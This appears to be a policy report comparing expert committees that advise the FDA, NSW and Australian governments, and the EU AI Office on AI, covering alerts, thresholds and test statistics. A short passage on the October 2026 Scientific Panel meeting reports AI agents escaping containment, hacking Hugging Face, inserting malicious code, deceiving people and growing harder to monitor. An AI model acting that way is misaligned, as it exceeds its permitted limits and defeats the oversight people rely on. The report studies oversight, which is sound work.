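At its second meeting, the committee considered products that might be used without a specialist checking each output. The FDA's discussion questions (FDA, 2025) began with a shortage of mental health care in the United States, which new devices might help relieve. By then the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-based devices, none for mental health, according to Hyman, Phelps & McNamara's *The AI Chatbot Is In*.

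The main hypothetical product was a prescription therapy chatbot for adults with major depressive disorder, as the law firm Orrick described in *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025). In other versions, people might buy the chatbot without a prescription, it might diagnose them as well as treat them, or children might use it. Craven (2025) reported in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* that committee members seemed shocked by the FDA's questions and were sometimes lost for words.

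Ami Bhatt, the cardiologist who chaired both meetings, said at the start that this one would not focus on broadly available AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) limits the subject to products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition, including those that help patients reach a professional. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression would therefore be covered, but a general chatbot that thousands of people consult about their depression might not be, even if some of the conversations were identical.

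Orrick reported that the committee made recommendations on premarket evidence, monitoring, labelling and integration with clinical care. ICT&health's *FDA assesses AI-driven digital mental health devices* (2025) reports that members were concerned that people are susceptible to what an AI system tells them, that suicidal thoughts are difficult to monitor, and that long-term use could have its own effects. *Paranoid Android*, a review of the meeting by the law firm AGG, also covers crisis escalation, which means passing a user in danger to a person who can help.

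These concerns require a different kind of trial from the one in the X-ray example. Many people seek treatment when their depression is at its worst, and some would recover anyway, so the trial needs a comparison group, such as similar patients on a waiting list. It also has to last long enough to show whether users become dependent on the chatbot or withdraw from other people.

Human involvement also has to take a different form with a therapy chatbot, because patients read its replies immediately, whereas a radiologist can correct a draft before it affects anyone. A clinician can still make the diagnosis, decide whether the chatbot is suitable, review the patient's progress and take over in a crisis. The committee's interest in escalation and clinical care fits this arrangement much better than it fits a product that diagnoses and treats people on its own.

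Escalation also needs staff. Imagine a chatbot with 10,000 users, of whom 100 express suicidal intentions in a given week. If the software recognises 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it sends 194 people to the crisis team. About half of them are not in immediate danger, and the software misses five people who are. A more sensitive setting would find some of those five but produce more false alarms. An assessor should therefore ask how many trained people are on duty to respond, as well as how accurate the detector is.

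### From advice to a discussion paper

On 30 September 2025, shortly before the second meeting, the FDA asked the public how to measure the real-world performance of AI devices. The request covered monitoring tools, interaction between people and AI, and the events that should trigger a new assessment, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

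The FDA's main response to the subjects of the two meetings was a discussion paper with 26 questions, published on 18 August 2026 (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026). Many companies had expected draft guidance, which would have shown what the FDA planned to require, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA's page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says that the agency is not proposing policy and has not addressed whether the ideas would need new legal powers.

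The paper proposes rating a device's risk on two scales: how far it directs or takes action, and how much harm a wrong output could do. The X-ray software would probably rank low on the first scale, because a radiologist reviews every draft, but fairly high on the second. A chatbot that diagnosed and treated depression without a clinician would rank high on both. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), an industry response, supported the two scales but asked the FDA to refine them. Covington pointed out that the paper does not specify how much evidence each level of risk would require or connect the levels to the three existing device classes.

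The FDA is considering an approach to premarket testing partly inspired by how human clinicians earn their credentials, as quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices*. A device would first undergo benchmark tests and then, depending on its risk, confirmation under clinical conditions. The comparison with clinicians has limits because good exam results are weaker evidence for a model than for a doctor, as NIST's profile had cautioned. Rajpurkar warned the committee in 2024 about the gap between medical exams and conversations with real patients. Some lawyers have questioned the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

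The FDA's most specific idea deals with foundation models that device makers do not control. A model's developer could voluntarily give the agency a confidential file about the model, which the FDA calls a master file. With the developer's permission, a device maker could refer to the file in its own application without seeing the trade secrets. The maker would still have to show that the finished device was safe and effective. Master files would help with the lack of information that troubled the committee, but only if developers chose to take part. A file can also go out of date, so the FDA separately asked how makers should detect changes to outside models, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

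The agency also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device was marketed if monitoring afterwards was strong. Yujan Shrestha of the consultancy Innolitics had proposed a similar approach at the 2024 public hearing. This could bring useful devices to patients sooner, but patients would bear the extra risk while evidence was collected. Dreyer had also told that meeting that many AI devices already on the market lacked sufficient oversight. The approach is reasonable only if monitoring would find a serious fault quickly and someone had the power to stop the device's use.

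It is difficult to say how much of this the committee caused. The discussion paper covers the same three topics as the 2024 meeting, but the FDA chose those topics and had already suggested in its briefing paper that monitoring could offset uncertainty at release. The committee probably gave the agency more confidence in its direction and a fuller list of things to measure. The master file comes closer to addressing a problem that the members had left open.

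Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the FDA had received hundreds of comments by 3 November 2026. The agency did not appear to have issued draft guidance by early December. After its 2019 discussion paper on AI devices, the FDA took years to issue the main guidance, but it authorised its first change control plans as early as 2020. Similarly, the tests and controls that the FDA accepts for the first generative device could set the standard for later ones. MedTech Dive reported after the August paper came out that no device on the market yet used generative AI in a regulated way.

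## Australia's review committees for government uses of AI

In Australia, expert committees review individual government AI projects, whereas the FDA's advisers discussed whole categories of medical product. Since March 2022, the state of New South Wales (NSW) has required its agencies to assess their AI projects, according to the NSW Department of Customer Service's *Answers to Questions on Notice* (2024), and to send the riskier ones to a group now called the AI Review Committee. The federal government announced a committee with the same name in June 2026. Both committees only advise, and the agency that wants the system decides whether to use it.

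### The national framework of 2024

On 21 June 2024 the federal, state and territory ministers for digital government published a common approach, the Australian Government's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024). It draws heavily on the rules in NSW, which the ministers credited as the first government in the world to mandate an AI assurance framework.

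The framework's five cornerstones are governance, data governance, a risk-based approach, standards and procurement. It also lists 27 practices under Australia's eight AI ethics principles.

| Principle | Practices |
|---|---|
| Human, societal and environmental wellbeing | Document the purpose; consult the people affected; assess the impact |
| Human-centred values | Comply with human rights law; involve people with different experiences; make the service accessible |
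| Fairness | Define fairness for the case; comply with discrimination law; check the data and design |
| Privacy protection and security | Comply with privacy law; use as little personal information as possible; secure the system |
| Reliability and safety | Use suitable data; run a pilot; test; monitor; be ready to switch the system off |
| Transparency and explainability | Disclose the use of AI; keep records; explain outcomes; support frontline staff |
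| Contestability | Know the legal duties; tell people how to challenge an outcome |
| Accountability | Assign responsibility; train staff; discuss risks openly; avoid over-reliance |

Several of these practices concern matters that no model test covers. For example, when an agency documents the purpose of a project, it should consider whether something other than AI would do the job better. The ministers also recognised a trade-off in pilots. If staff check every answer during a pilot, applicants are safe, but the agency learns little about what will happen when nobody is checking.

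The framework sets no pass marks, and a low-risk project need not follow every practice in detail. It advises governments to consider an internal or external review body for high-risk uses, but each government decides whether to have one and which projects to send to it.

### Which projects go to the NSW committee

NSW has twice changed its threshold for sending projects to its review body. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *NSW Government Artificial Intelligence Assurance Framework* explains that in 2022 a project went to the body if it was worth more than A$5 million, or if the agency judged that the risk remaining after safeguards was mid-range or higher. An agency that rejected the body's advice was supposed to record its reasons.

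The original rules (NSW Government, 2022) exempted widely available commercial products, such as smartphone assistants, if an agency used them as intended and did not customise them. On its face, the exemption would also have covered an ordinary subscription to a chatbot like ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022.

In 2024 the state's digital agency, Digital NSW, classified all generative AI solutions as higher risk. Agencies had to refer a project to the committee if its risk remained high or greater after all safeguards, OpenGov Asia reported. But the NSW Government's announcement, *New AI framework upholds safe use of transformative technology*, described the committee as reviewing projects that were higher risk and also cost more than A$5 million. Under that description, the committee would not review a cheaper project even if its risk remained high after safeguards.

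A system's cost no longer determines whether an agency must refer it for review. Under the current rules, set out in Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee*, agencies must refer any system that the state's AI Assessment Framework rates as high or critical risk before safeguards are taken into account. This is an improvement because, under the older versions, a team could avoid review by listing enough safeguards to lower its own rating, when an independent reviewer should have checked whether those safeguards would work.

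The national science agency, CSIRO, helped the state redesign the scoring. CSIRO's *Building trust in government AI* separates intrinsic risks, which exist whoever or whatever does the task, from design risks, which depend on choices such as how much the system does without a person. Deciding who gets emergency housing, for example, is risky even if a clerk does it by hand. An agency using AI can lower the design risk, such as by letting people correct errors, but the intrinsic risk remains. Thirty-two listed uses, including health diagnosis, count as critical from the start.

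CSIRO reported testing the tool's scoring on more than 2,400 uses of AI, but only 20 of them were reference cases with a known risk level. Even if the tool rated all 20 correctly, its true error rate could be as high as about 14% under the usual statistical assumptions. CSIRO concluded that some cases still need expert judgement.

### A chatbot for flood grants

To illustrate the process, this section uses a hypothetical chatbot that helps people apply for flood recovery grants. It is based on an official example of a high-risk system in NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework*. NSWEduChat, a generative AI tool for the state's public schools, would be an obvious real example. The NSW Department of Education says that the tool aligns with the AI Assessment Framework, but neither its assessment nor any committee advice about it appears to be public.

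The project team first records what the chatbot does and who is responsible for it, then answers 16 questions about matters such as its autonomy, the data it uses and the decisions it influences. Digital NSW's *AI for public servants* puts the time needed at 15 minutes, compared with 40 hours or more for the old assessment. The tool calculates the risk rating from the answers, so the team no longer chooses it, but careless answers could still lower the rating. The tool rates the flood chatbot as high risk because it could collect sensitive personal information and influence the advice that applicants receive.

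With that rating, the agency must carry out a privacy impact assessment, get cyber security and legal reviews, and meet accessibility requirements. The team can also answer more detailed questions that match particular risks to safeguards. These are optional but recommended, according to Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment Framework*, a case study written for public servants. For the flood chatbot, the team might identify the risk that a family misses a deadline because the chatbot gave the wrong date.

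The agency then signs off the assessment, saves it in its records and enters the chatbot in its AI register. It refers the project to the committee through a secretariat, and the committee reviews the system alongside the agency's assessment. The members would also need the compulsory reviews, the test questions and results, and the terms of the contract with the supplier, because the 16 answers alone would give them little to examine.

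Suppose the committee advises the agency to launch in one district first, show the official rule beside each answer, and stop the chatbot from asking for bank details. The agency is free to accept the first two suggestions and reject the third because bank details speed up payments. Under the 2022 rules, it should record its reason, but that requirement does not appear on the committee's current page. If the agency later changes the chatbot's features, data or purpose, it has to run the assessment again.

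### Evidence that only the supplier holds

The flood chatbot would probably run on a commercial model that the agency can use but not inspect. The agency can answer some of the committee's questions with its own tests, but it depends on the supplier to answer others.

| Question | What the agency can find out | What it needs from the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Are the answers correct? | Its error rate on questions written by grants staff | Whether published test scores come from questions the model saw in training |
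| Does it work in other languages? | Its error rate in, say, Arabic and Vietnamese | How much training data there was in each language |
| Are applicants' details safe? | What the chatbot reveals when testers try to extract data | What the supplier stores, who can read it and whether it trains on it |
| Can users get round the safeguards? | Which attacks work for the agency's own testers | Attacks and incidents the supplier already knows about |
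| Will next month's version behave the same way? | How the current version behaves | When the model will change, and how |

The agency can reduce some of these gaps through the chatbot's design. If the chatbot only explains the rules and sends applicants to an ordinary secure form, the supplier will receive far fewer personal details. Some people will type them in anyway, so the agency might also remove names and account numbers before a message reaches the model. But the agency can't know in advance how future versions of the model will behave, so it needs a contract that guarantees notice of changes and enough time to repeat its tests.

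Much therefore depends on what the agency negotiated before the committee saw the project. A committee that asks for the supplier's test results after the contract is signed may find that the agency has no right to them. The national framework tells governments to consider requiring proof of performance testing throughout a system's life, and to check whether a vendor can support a review after an incident or complaint. It specifically warns about foundation models as "black box" systems. Yet the Audit Office of NSW's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026) found that only one of ten NSW agencies had considered the particular risks of AI in its procurement arrangements.

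The federal government has had the same difficulty with suppliers. After an incident involving OpenAI affected Services Australia, the agency that pays federal benefits, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) examined how prepared the government was. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that AI developers know the most about their models' capabilities and emerging risks, and that the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure were inadequate. The department recommended that the government consider mandatory safety reports with deadlines.

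### How many projects the NSW committee has reviewed

The only published count of the committee's assessments appears to be in a news report, Brookes's *NSW govt to refresh AI framework*. In its first year, the committee passed about a dozen assessments, all of which needed changes first. They included health and emergency projects and a facial matching system to speed up checks on people who work with children. The changes suggest that the committee did more than approve paperwork. But without seeing its advice, outsiders cannot tell whether it asked for a redesign or a clearer privacy notice, or whether any agency withdrew a project instead of changing it.

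NSW agencies use far more AI than that. iTnews' *NSW auditor* reported that a 2025 audit counted 357 AI tools at 21 of the state's 26 largest agencies. The two counts don't give a meaningful rate of review, because they cover different periods and many of the tools may be low risk. A 2024 study by the NSW Ombudsman, covered in iTnews' *More than 275 AI and automated decision tools in NSW public sector*, is more informative. It found little evidence of external or independent assessment of the automated systems agencies had reported.

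The Audit Office's 2026 report offers the best evidence on whether agencies carry out the self-assessment. Of the 15 AI projects it selected at ten agencies, 13 had been through the framework. The other two began before the framework existed, but the agencies still need to assess them because the current rules apply throughout a system's life. Four of the 15 projects had no cyber risk assessment. Four of the ten agencies listed only assessed systems in their AI registers, which makes it hard to notice systems that missed a required assessment. The auditors told agencies to complete all required assessments by 30 June 2027.

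The same report describes one of the first projects to go to the committee, a system that detects seatbelt offences in roadside photographs. It classifies images and does not generate content. Transport for NSW had the system delete photographs that show no offence and crop those that people review. At least three people check a possible offence before a driver receives a penalty. These safeguards are sensible, but the auditors did not report which, if any, came from the committee.

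A good review at launch may also be weak evidence of how a system performs several years later. Revenue NSW, which collects fines, uses a model to identify vulnerable people so it can spare them measures such as taking money from their wages. The agency reported 97% accuracy in July 2021, but test records showed 83% in April 2025, according to Cyber Daily's account of the Audit Office of NSW's *Revenue NSW’s administration of hardship assistance*. Revenue NSW had set no accuracy target, so the auditors could not say whether 83% met its expectations. It also had not rechecked the tool against the state's framework. Even a target for overall accuracy would not have shown how many vulnerable people the model missed.

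The NSW committee was still operating in September 2026, with 12 members, 10 of them from outside the state government. Its chair was Ed Santow, a former federal Human Rights Commissioner. *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy* (Gliddon, 2026) reports that in July the state replaced its AI ethics policy with an operational policy that requires each agency to appoint an accountable official. The Audit Office plans a performance audit of agencies' use of AI, which could establish what happened to the committee's advice.

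### The federal committee

In November 2025, the federal government announced its plan for a committee and said it would make AI impact assessments mandatory, according to the Digital Transformation Agency (2025), which runs the committee. Project teams carry out these assessments themselves, using the Australian Government's *Guidance for the AI impact assessment tool* (2025).

All six of the committee's members work for the federal government, whereas outside experts dominate the NSW committee. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) named its chief executive, Chris Fechner, as chair. The others include the Privacy Commissioner, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the head of Australia's AI Safety Institute. The members know how departments work and may find it easier to handle confidential material, but they will be judging projects from the government that employs them.

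Agencies are to send the committee new uses of AI that are still rated high risk after safeguards, along with any they consider highly sensitive, complex or novel. The committee can also examine serious AI incidents, but only after the agency has finished its own response.

The federal threshold has the weakness that NSW removed. Suppose a federal agency proposed the flood chatbot, rated it high risk, and then lowered the rating to medium because staff would check a sample of its answers. The agency would not have to refer the project unless it also considered the chatbot sensitive, complex or novel. Without a referral, the committee would never ask how large the sample was or what staff would do about the errors they found. The federal rule does save members' time for projects whose risks are hardest to reduce. As a reasonable compromise, the committee could examine a random selection of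 projects that agencies had downgraded from high risk.

The timetable in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* allowed for one or two trial reviews in late 2026. By early 2027 the committee is supposed to be reviewing every high-risk case, meeting every six weeks and giving agencies written advice. That means eight or nine meetings a year for the whole federal government, so a sudden rise in referrals could leave little time for each project.

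The committee was due to meet for the first time in late June 2026, and the Digital Transformation Agency promised to publish its terms of reference and a communiqué from later meetings. No completed review appears to have been published. The agency has not promised to publish the written advice on individual projects, which outsiders would need in order to see what the committee changed.

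## The European Union's Scientific Panel

The European Union's Scientific Panel can send officials a formal warning, called a qualified alert, about a general-purpose AI model. The officials must then decide within two weeks whether to act. In the United States and Australia, by contrast, officials can usually leave a committee's advice unanswered.

Those officials work in the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models (models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks) in all 27 member states. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". *Article 68* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines this as a risk that comes from a model's high-impact capabilities, can spread widely, and significantly affects the EU market through the model's reach or its harm to health, safety, rights or society.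 The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. The evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), which makes it smaller than the panel.

### Sixty experts from 37 countries

Article 68 of the Act required the European Commission to set up the panel, and the Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) set the detailed rules. Its *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) opened applications on 16 June 2025. Candidates needed a PhD or equivalent experience, and proven expertise in at least one of eight fields, including testing models, offensive hacking, and measuring the computing power used in training. Applications closed in September, but the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the 60 members only on 1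 June 2026, two months before enforcement began.

At least 48 of the panel's 60 members, or four-fifths, must be nationals of the EU or of Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. The list published by the European Commission has 49. Each of these countries should have between one and three members if it has suitable applicants. Every EU country has at least one, as do Norway and Iceland. The 11 members from elsewhere include two Americans and two Canadians, one of whom is Yoshua Bengio, who spoke to the US National AI Advisory Committee in 2023.

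Country quotas can keep out a better candidate. The regulation partly addresses this by letting the Commission depart from the one-to-three rule if following it would leave a gap in the panel's expertise. The quotas are also useful because a government is more likely to accept a warning about a popular model if it doesn't come mainly from experts in two or three large countries.

Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. They vote by simple majority to recommend a chair and vice-chair, whom the Commission appoints. The panel nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as vice-chair.

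### Independence from companies and from the Commission

The regulation bars panel members from working for, or having a contract with, a provider of AI systems or models if the relationship "could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) left out that condition. The omission could matter because, under the Act, any body that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name is a provider. A university that built a chatbot for its students might qualify, and most panel members work in academia. Read literally, the call would then exclude many of the people the Commission wanted, so the regulation's version is more workable.

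Either version is stricter than the practice at the US President's science council, where the heads of Nvidia and Meta are members. Past work for an AI company does not disqualify anyone, but members must declare it. The form in the call covers the previous five years of jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts, seats on decision-making or scientific advisory bodies, and research money paid to the applicant or the applicant's institution. It also covers current investments. Members must declare relevant circumstances of close family too, and update the form when anything changes. The Commission publishes the declarations, so outsiders can see which members once worked for a company that the panel is advising on.

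Members also sign a declaration of confidentiality, and the Commission may dismiss a member who reveals confidential information. This rule protects companies' secrets but also limits what a member who disagrees with the panel or the AI Office can tell the public.

Article 68 forbids members to seek or take instructions from anyone, but the Commission still has considerable influence over their work. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, jointly run the panel's secretariat, and the panel can adopt its rules of procedure only with the secretariat's agreement. The Commission chooses which members carry out a task, after consulting the chair. It pays members who lead or contribute to tasks requested by the AI Office. The regulation provides no such pay for work that members start themselves, including alerts, so an expert with limited time has a financial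 reason to put the office's requests first.

### How an alert works

According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can issue an alert only if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. This is a low standard of proof, which is appropriate because an alert starts an inquiry and does not itself restrict the model.

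Members may decide at any time to prepare an alert, without a request from the AI Office. If at least three members ask for a hearing with outside parties, the chair may have the secretariat organise one, and the Commission must publish its conclusions. Companies, national governments and members of the public cannot issue alerts, but they could bring evidence to a panel member.

The panel needs a simple majority of its members to adopt an alert, which most naturally means 31 of the 60, however many vote. It may add more specific procedures. Its rules of procedure must also cover voting by silence, in which a proposal passes if nobody objects in time. The regulation leaves unclear whether silence could count towards the majority for an alert.

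The alert must give reasons, describe the relevant facts, and name a contact at the company that provides the model. Members may add anything else they consider relevant, including information they gathered themselves. Neither the Act nor the regulation requires a particular test, a probability of harm, or a description of contrary evidence. An alert would be easier to judge if members supplied all three where possible.

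The panel sends the alert through a secure system and can later correct or withdraw it. The AI Office must then evaluate the alert and decide whether to use its powers to demand information, test the model or request changes. If the office decides to use none of these powers, it closes the alert. The two-week period starts on the day the alert is complete, so a request for more information pauses this period until the panel replies. Before acting, the office must inform the AI Board, which the European Commission describes as a body of representatives from each member state.

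*Recital 163*, a passage from the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes a stronger role for alerts, saying that they "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". But a recital only helps interpret a law, and Article 90 provides that the Commission "may" use its powers. The Commission can also investigate or classify a model without hearing from the panel. The alert's main legal effect is therefore to make the office take a decision by a deadline, a power that the other committees in the United States and Australia lack.

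The regulation does not require the office to explain why it closed an alert, although the office must give the panel reasons when it refuses a request for company documents. The regulation requires the panel's opinions and recommendations to be published, with exceptions for secrets, but has no rule on publishing alerts. The office could close an alert that 40 experts supported without anyone outside learning of it. A duty to give the panel written reasons would add little to the office's work.

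### An alert about a hypothetical model

Suppose a company sells access to a general-purpose model called Model K. It has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the company trained it on 15 trillion tokens of text. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens:

6 × (7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

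According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Model K's training took about a third fewer than that, so the presumption does not apply.

Two panel members give Model K ordinary software tools and ask it to break into simulated hospital networks. It succeeds in 12 of 20 attempts, while the best model of that size a year earlier succeeded once. They use only the version any customer can buy. They conclude that an attacker could use it against hospitals anywhere in the EU, and they draft an alert.

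The panel would be wise to cite both grounds in an alert about a model that may belong in the systemic-risk class. The second ground is the obvious one for such a model, but Article 52(4), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, lets the Commission designate the model after an alert on the first, the concrete risk. If an alert cited only the second ground, the company's lawyers could raise a technical objection. The objection would probably achieve little, because the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative.

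| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Of the 60 members, 33 vote for the alert, nine vote against and 18 do not vote. The alert passes, and the panel sends it. |
| 8 | The AI Office asks which tools and instructions the testers gave the model. |
| 15 | The panel replies. The alert is now complete, and the two weeks begin. |
| 29 | The office must have decided whether to act or close the alert. |

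If only 35 members had voted and 29 of them had supported the alert, it would have failed despite a large majority of the votes cast. Not voting therefore has the same effect as voting against the alert.

If the office decides to act, it informs the AI Board and asks the company for its internal test results. It may also want to test Model K itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the office's power to investigate systemic risks covers models with systemic risk, so the Commission might first have to put Model K in that class. The office can instead test a model to check whether the company is meeting its legal duties, if the company's documents are not enough to tell.

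If the tests raise a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can ask the company to reduce the risk, for example by blocking requests to attack a network. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can also ask the company to restrict the model's sale, withdraw the model or recall it. The company can instead offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding.

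Responding to an emergency is harder. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows temporary measures, including keeping a model off the market, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage. But the Commission must first find, at least on the face of the evidence, that the company has broken the Act. Model K's ability to break into hospitals would not be enough by itself. Its maker also had fewer duties to break because Model K was not in the systemic-risk class.

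### Access to company documents and models

The panel cannot itself demand documents from a company. A rapporteur, the member leading a task, can ask the AI Office to have the Commission do so if at least a third of the panel, currently 20 members, agrees. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request goes no further than necessary. The office must decide within two weeks of a complete request and take trade secrets into account.

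If the Commission agrees, the company has to answer, and it can be fined if the information is incorrect, incomplete or misleading, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. The risk of a fine makes the answers more trustworthy than a vendor's voluntary statement to an Australian agency. Only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally two, may read the documents, and only for a limited time. The office can refuse access at this stage too if it foresees a security risk.

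These limits would create two problems for an alert. The regulation allows only a rapporteur appointed by the secretariat to request documents, so members who begin an alert on their own may have to rely on public evidence. If a rapporteur obtains the documents, up to 57 other members may have to vote on the alert without reading them. The rapporteur could write them a summary that leaves out the secrets, if the confidentiality rules allow it.

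Members can get much deeper access by testing a model for the Commission. Under the 2026 regulation, the Commission can appoint panel members directly, without the open call it normally needs for outside evaluators. It may demand access to the source code, the model's weights (its parameters), and the computers that run it. This access can match or exceed that of the company's own employees. The Commission can also make the company turn off logging of the tests, which should help keep the test questions secret.

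Before appointing a tester, the Commission checks whether the candidate has had contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. The company may object to a tester in writing. A panel member who tests a model must give up any current panel task that the testing might bias. No other body in this report appears to have a comparable way to access a company's systems, although the Commission, rather than the panel, decides when to use it.

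### Advice on testing and classification

The panel's routine work is likely to affect more models than its alerts do. Under Article 68, the panel is to help develop methods for evaluating general-purpose models, including benchmarks, and advise on which models belong in the systemic-risk class. National regulators can also ask for its help, through the AI Office, when they investigate AI products sold in their countries.

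Model K shows why classification needs technical advice. Training computation is easy to compare across models, and a company can estimate it before a model is finished, but it only roughly indicates what the model can do. Better data or training methods may make a smaller model as capable as an older, larger one. The Act therefore requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with technical progress. Below the threshold, the Commission can consider other criteria. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) gives the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the number of registered users as examples.

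The panel can draw on six outside reports that the Joint Research Centre commissioned on these questions, listed by the European Commission (2025). One deals with computation thresholds, another with the role of safety benchmarks, and a third with when changes in a modified model's behaviour make it a new model. The last question matters because, if a hospital software firm retrains Model K on medical records, somebody must decide whether the old test results still apply and which company has to produce new ones.

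The Commission also needs a way to check the numbers companies give it. Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argued in an open letter that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that they want the EU to be able to verify computing use and test results independently. The call for panel members specifically sought people who could work on verifying computation, so the panel should be able to propose a method.

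### The special meeting of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. The Commission's page on the panel lists three subjects for the meeting. The first was loss-of-control incidents, in which a model acts outside the limits its operators set. The second was monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing, for instance by reading its written reasoning. The third was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same.

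Several incidents preceded the meeting. Stan reported that in July an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that shortly before the meeting, Virkkunen spoke publicly about AI agents that over the summer had escaped their environments, inserted malicious code and deceived people.

The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their safety and security practices. Asking for every case is sensible because the incidents reported in newspapers may be a small and unusual sample. Uuk writes that the Commission also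 wanted to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. Members discussed the scope of their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation and social risks, weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control. The Commission's account mentions no qualified alert and no finished opinion. An alert need not be public, so the omission is weak evidence that the panel has sent none. The account also does not state whether members will see the companies' answers to the questions the panel helped to write.

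### The Advisory Forum

The Commission gets the views of interested parties from a separate body, the Advisory Forum, which it appointed on the same day as the panel. It chose the forum's 174 members from more than 700 applications. According to the Commission's *Article 67* page, the membership must balance commercial and non-commercial interests, and small and large companies. Five organisations have permanent seats: the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity, and three European standards bodies.

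| | Scientific Panel | Advisory Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Whom members speak for | Themselves, as experts | Industry, start-ups, civil society and academia |
| People who work for AI companies | Excluded | Allowed |
| Main subject | General-purpose AI models | The whole AI Act |
| Who can start work | The AI Office, national regulators or members themselves | The Commission or the AI Board, for formal advice |
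| Formal warnings | Qualified alerts | None |

The separation lets the Commission hear from companies without giving them a vote on whether a competitor's model is dangerous. In the United States, independent experts and industry representatives can sit on the same committee.

On 16 November 2026 the forum's members elected two co-chairs, Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe for the non-commercial side and Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese AI company, for the commercial side. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that members also discussed AI companions and AI agents, two subjects on which the AI Office may want advice.

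*Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), by ECNL, a civil society group with a member in the forum, objects that only 36 of the forum's 174 members (21%) represent registered non-profit organisations. This figure alone does not prove that commercial interests dominate, because academics can also count as non-commercial. ECNL's complaint about timing is stronger. The Commission took nine months after applications closed to choose the members, and during the first half of 2026 it worked on guidelines for banned and high-risk uses of AI without the forum's advice.

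## What a test of generative AI can and cannot show

Committee members have to decide how much a test result proves, whether they test models themselves, as the EU's panel may, or read other people's results. This is hard even for a single test of one fixed version of a model, and changes between versions make it harder.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a company tests a chatbot on n independent questions, drawn at random from those that users will ask, and gets no harmful answers. If the chatbot's true failure rate is p, the probability of a clean test is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

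(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials with no failures, a failure rate of 1 in 100 is still plausible. To rule out rates above 1 in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 with one failure. Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high, since a chatbot that holds 100,000 conversations a day would fail 100 times a day.

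Benchmarks usually produce a score instead. If a model answers 80% of 500 independent questions correctly, the standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary from one random set of questions to another, is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500) ≈ 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 3.5 points, so the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 76.5% to 83.5%.

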